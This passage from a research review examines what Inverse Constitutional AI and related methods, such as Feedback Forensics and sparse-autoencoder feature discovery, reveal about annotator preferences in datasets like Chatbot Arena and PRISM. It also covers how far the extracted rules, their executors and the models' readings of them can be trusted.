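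| Trait (strength) | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Non-experts, set 1 | Non-experts, set 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

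All three kinds of annotator reward the same traits, but experts generally reward them least and GPT-4-Turbo most. The differences are modest. If one answer was longer in nearly every pair, experts chose the longer one about 65% of the time (a strength of 0.30) and GPT-4-Turbo about 69% (0.38).

The two sets of choices for each kind of person give a baseline that the two-user study lacked. The two expert sets differ by at most 0.02 on any of these traits, and so do the two non-expert sets. Experts and non-experts differ more on verbosity, by 0.05 to 0.07, but barely on bold and italics. GPT-4-Turbo is almost the same as the non-experts on length but stands out for favoring formatting and formal language. A developer who replaced non-expert annotators with this model would therefore get data with about the same length preference but a somewhat stronger preference for structure and bold text.

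Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI annotators may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do, so a list of simple traits explains more of their choices. Experts may also pay more attention to whether an answer is correct and less to its style, although the figures for style cannot confirm this. GPT-4-Turbo's higher score on formality may come partly from how formality was measured. Another language model decided which answer was more formal, and the two models may judge formality by a standard that people don't share.

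The table shows the five traits on which the annotators differed most, and the largest gap is 0.08. On Chatbot Arena, the gap in verbosity between emails and songs was 0.24. The Chatbot Arena figures come from much smaller subsets and are noisier, but what people ask for seems to affect the recorded preferences at least as much as the kind of annotator does.

### Explaining the preferences of groups

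The web page for Findeis and colleagues' ICAI software lists understanding differences between user groups as one of its uses. They are more cautious in the paper, warning that because several explanations can fit the same choices, malicious users could cherry-pick the ones that support discriminatory statements or beliefs they already hold.

One of Group B's constitutions in the PRISM results has a rule favouring the answer that "emphasizes individual decision-making". The rule comes from the lowest-scoring of the six runs, and neither of the other two printed constitutions for the group contains anything like it. Yet someone who wanted to portray people from that region as individualists could easily quote the rule as a finding. Anyone who publishes a constitution about a group should therefore also publish the results of every run and the number of pairs behind each rule.

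A different risk with personal constitutions is that they may pick up a harmful bias in someone's choices, and a model personalised with those rules would act on it. The researchers advise users to check the rules against their own values before using them. They regard the ability to read and edit the rules as an advantage over an ordinary reward model, in which such a bias would be harder to see.

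The software also displays a warning against misreading the result whenever it generates a constitution, since the method describes a particular set of choices and not how the annotators reasoned. Someone who later comes across the rules in an article or a slide deck will not see this warning.

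## How far the rules can be trusted

A rule can match annotators' choices without being the reason for them. In ICAI, a rule scores well when a language model's votes on it agree with those choices, but the agreement could come from another trait that often occurs alongside the one in the rule. Findeis and colleagues say that they do not show causality, and they list several other limits. Later work has tested some of these limits, as well as the possibility that models may interpret the rules differently from people, which the ICAI paper discusses only briefly.

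### Correlation and cause

The obvious explanation of a pattern can be wrong. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a different method to look for patterns in preference data, including a dataset called Community Alignment. In that dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, after allowing for length. The researchers read the conversations and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely to explain the pattern, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

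Findeis and colleagues reply that a harmful rule that fits the data is worth knowing about regardless of the annotators' reasons, because a reward model learns only from their choices and may pick up the same rule. A model trained on Community Alignment might penalize sustainability even when a user asks for an eco-friendly hotel. This is a good reason to run an audit, but a model may also not pick up a pattern that the audit finds, as largely happened with Markdown in Ferrara and colleagues' model. The remedy also depends on the cause of the pattern, since off-topic answers and political hostility call for different ones.

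Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down their reasons, which allows a partial check. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model compare the annotator's explanation with the four traits their method had picked out as distinguishing the two answers. At least one trait matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four traits drawn at random from the rest. So the method often finds differences that annotators say they cared about, although people are not always good at explaining their own choices. The ICAI paper has no comparable test.

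### Different lists, similar scores

Several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Clifford and colleagues found an example when they ran ICAI on PRISM with two models. The constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of unseen choices and the one from GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. But the first ten rules from DeepSeek include ones about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the first ten from GPT-4o-mini include ones about inviting the user to say more and giving advice on managing cash flow.

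The scores may be close partly because each model used its own judgement when its rules did not help. Some rules, such as one against mentioning earlier recipe failures, are so narrow that they can decide very few conversations. If the models did rely on their own judgement, neither list explains much of the data, which is a worse problem than having two good explanations.

Findeis and colleagues point out that a reader can at least compare two constitutions, which is hard to do with two sets of reward-model parameters. This is useful only to someone who has run the method more than once.

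A short list also loses information. The ICAI paper recommends an ordinary reward model when accuracy matters most, and suggests that richer constitutions might be a compromise. But when Clifford and colleagues decided each pair by a majority vote of the rules, they gained little from using more than 20 or 30 rules. On Chatbot Arena, the results got worse because weak rules began to outvote better ones.

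### Does the model read a rule as a person would?

ICAI uses a language model, not a person, to judge whether an answer is assertive or vague, so the results depend on how the model interprets those words. For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues checked such judgments on 100 random Chatbot Arena comparisons and ten traits. One author labelled all of them without seeing the models' votes, first deciding whether a trait was relevant to the pair and then which answer showed more of it.

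The table gives two percentages for each model. The first is how often it picked the same answer as the person when both marked the trait as relevant. The second is how often they agreed on whether the trait was relevant. Guessing would give about 50% on either. The two GPT models had to give the same vote three times for it to count, while Gemini voted once, as it did in the main Feedback Forensics experiments.

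| Trait (same answer / same relevance) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 90 / 53 | 92 / 71 | 90 / 72 |
| has more structured formatting | 100 / 48 | 92 / 67 | 88 / 67 |
| makes more confident statements | 57 / 61 | 89 / 49 | 80 / 61 |
| is more factually correct | 48 / 70 | 89 / 66 | 61 / 86 |
| Mean of all ten traits | 68 / 73 | 92 / 74 | 86 / 78 |

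GPT-4o-mini, which cast the votes in the ICAI bias audit, recognised length and structure well but did little better than chance on confidence. The audit's results on length and lists are therefore much more reliable than its result on assertiveness.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model reads a rule as a person would with probability *q*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' choices. If *a* is the accuracy that a human reader would have measured, the model will measure *m*, where

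$$m - 0.5 = (2q - 1)(a - 0.5)$$

Random mistakes therefore pull every result towards 50%. On Chatbot Arena, the length rule and the definitive-stance rule both had a measured accuracy of 57.1%. With *q* at 0.90, the corrected figure for length is about 59%, so misreading hardly changes it. With *q* at 0.57, the corrected figure for assertiveness would be just over 100%, which is impossible, because the measured accuracy would have been only 57% even if voters had chosen the assertive answer every time.

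GPT-4o-mini may have applied the stance rule more accurately than the confidence trait. The wording is different, and the model applied the rule to only 11.4% of pairs, perhaps the clearest ones. The 57% is also imprecise because it comes from at most 61 comparisons. If neither explains the result, the model's mistakes were not random, and its votes partly followed something else that voters like, such as length or structure. Findeis and colleagues saw signs of this with Gemini, which tended to vote for the same answers on factual correctness that it rated as longer, better structured and more confident. They note that the model's own biases may exaggerate such links.

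Feedback Forensics provides better evidence of a preference for confidence. Gemini matched the person on confidence 80% of the time, and going by its votes on which answer was more confident, Chatbot Arena users chose that answer in about 61% of relevant pairs. A newer version of the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.11 for the strength of this preference, and 0.14 to 0.18 for verbosity. These intervals account for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not for errors the model makes in judging the trait.

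Even for length, GPT-4o-mini and the person agreed on whether the rule was relevant in only 53% of comparisons. This fits the audit, where the model applied the length rule to almost every Chatbot Arena pair. But anyone can check the length result by counting words, unlike the assertiveness result.

With only one labeller, it's hard to tell whether a disagreement means the model was wrong or the trait was ambiguous. The labeller found relevance harder to judge than direction, so some of the ambiguity is probably real. The team later added a second labeller, and in November 2026 it collected votes from five newer models on the same comparisons.

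### From a list of rules to a decision

Even if a model reads every rule correctly, a list of rules does not determine a choice. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter and gets two answers, one more detailed and one more concise. If the constitution favours both detail and concision, something else has to settle the conflict. Clifford and colleagues call it the executor. In ICAI, the executor is a language model with the constitution in its prompt, and nobody can see how it weighs the rules.

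They compared this executor with more transparent ones that combine the votes of individual rules. The simplest is a majority vote. A priority vote follows the applicable rule that was most accurate on the training data. A decision tree checks one rule at a time, and LightGBM combines many small trees. They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six models each, giving 18 combinations, and constitutions of up to 30 rules. The table shows the average share of unseen choices that each executor reproduced. ICAI+ is their refined version of the method.

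| Executor | ICAI rules | ICAI+ rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With ordinary ICAI rules, the language model and the majority vote chose the same answer on 73.4% of pairs, so they disagreed on about 27 in every 100. Exactly one of them matches the annotator whenever they disagree, so the accuracies in the table imply that the language model was right on about 15 of these and the majority vote on about 11. Some of the model's advantage may come from its own preferences rather than the rules, which would improve the score without making the constitution a better explanation.

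Decision trees did worst, even though a small tree is easy to follow. Clifford and colleagues prove that trees count votes very inefficiently. If an odd number *d* of rules all vote, a tree that always matches the majority needs at least 2<sup>(*d*−1)/2</sup> end points. The path to any end point that outputs A must include at least (*d*+1)/2 votes for A, since otherwise the remaining votes could give B the majority. That leaves at most (*d*−1)/2 votes free to vary, so each end point covers at most 2<sup>(*d*−1)/2</sup> of the 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> combinations in which A wins. With 29 rules, the tree would need at least 16,384 end points, so a tree small enough to read can use only a few of them.

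ICAI+ tries to improve the rules. It tests each candidate on up to 100 pairs and discards those that rarely apply or predict poorly. For middling rules, usually those with an accuracy between 55% and 65%, it shows a language model cases where the rule succeeded and failed, and asks for a better version. The new versions often include exceptions. One favours specifics about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", so the executor doesn't have to resolve that conflict itself.

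With these refined rules, agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and their accuracies became almost equal. A developer could therefore use the majority vote, which anyone can check, with little loss of accuracy. But the model and the vote still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs, and the refined rules may be less useful for finding biases. Many of them are about giving correct, complete or specific information, which is good advice but reveals little about what is peculiar to a dataset.

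The choice of executor affects only whole constitutions, including the ones for individual users and groups. The bias audits score each rule separately, so conflicts between rules don't arise.

### Disagreement between models

Models can read the same rule differently, which affects both audits and constitutions. Clifford and colleagues gave the same 60 ICAI rules to all six models. When two models both considered a rule relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is noise. Refinement barely raised agreement between models, to 73.0% for ICAI+ rules.

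Weaker models account for much of the gap. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the others only about 66% of the time, and without it the average is about 75%. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o reached 79.9% agreement, close to the average for repeated runs of one model. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the ICAI audit, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 73.9% of votes. It would be better to repeat the audit today with a stronger model, and preferably two from different developers, to see which results depend on the choice of model.

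An 80.5% match between runs also means a model reverses its vote about one time in five. Random reversals make a real preference look weaker but do not create one. A consistent misreading is more dangerous. For example, a model that mistakes length for confidence will do so on every run and can produce a convincing but false result.

### Other ways to find the rules

Researchers have since tried to improve ICAI's candidate rules. Henneking and Beger (2025) changed how the method generates, embeds and clusters rules. *Democratic ICAI* (2026) uses a structured debate between personas to produce better ones, according to Clifford and colleagues.

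Movva and colleagues find traits with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, rather than having a language model propose them. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, based on five pairs where it is especially strong, and another model checks the description on 300 new pairs. The researchers use the annotators' choices only after these steps, to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

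They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The researchers also compared their ten strongest features with ICAI's ten on each of five datasets. In tests that controlled for length, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. The two methods did equally well on one dataset, which was about safety. Controlling for length probably put ICAI at a disadvantage, because its rules often concern length. The researchers consider the methods complementary, with ICAI finding broader principles.

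The two methods agree on formatting. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 points, even after controlling for length. Because of that control, the study cannot confirm ICAI's length result. The methods differ on assertiveness. PRISM annotators disliked answers that gave definitive opinions (−8 points), while the ICAI audit found no preference either way. GPT-4o-mini's errors could have hidden a preference of this size.

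ICAI's finding that PRISM annotators favour neutrality also needs qualifying. Movva and colleagues found that the annotators liked a neutral, formal tone (+9 points) but disliked answers that declined to express an opinion on controversial topics (−14). ICAI's rule about putting neutrality ahead of information could cover both kinds of answer, so its 58.0% accuracy does not show that people wanted a chatbot to withhold its opinion.

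ICAI can also miss biases. Findeis and colleagues warn that a list without harmful rules is not evidence that the data is harmless, but they expect the method to find prominent biases more reliably than rare ones. On Chatbot Arena, the strongest effect that Movva and colleagues found was a dislike of refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. None of ICAI's ten rules for the dataset captured this dislike. In many of the pairs with a refusal, one answer rightly refused a toxic request and the other complied.

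Feedback Forensics, which has refusal on its fixed list of traits, did detect the bias against refusals. Refusal was relevant to only 7% of its Chatbot Arena pairs, but voters rejected the answer that refused in about seven out of eight of them. At 7%, a rule about refusals would fall below ICAI's default 10% floor, so ICAI would discard it.

Leaving out such a rule can have serious consequences. A small reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena scored 8.9% on the safety part of a standard test where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, and performance on the rest of the test did not fall.
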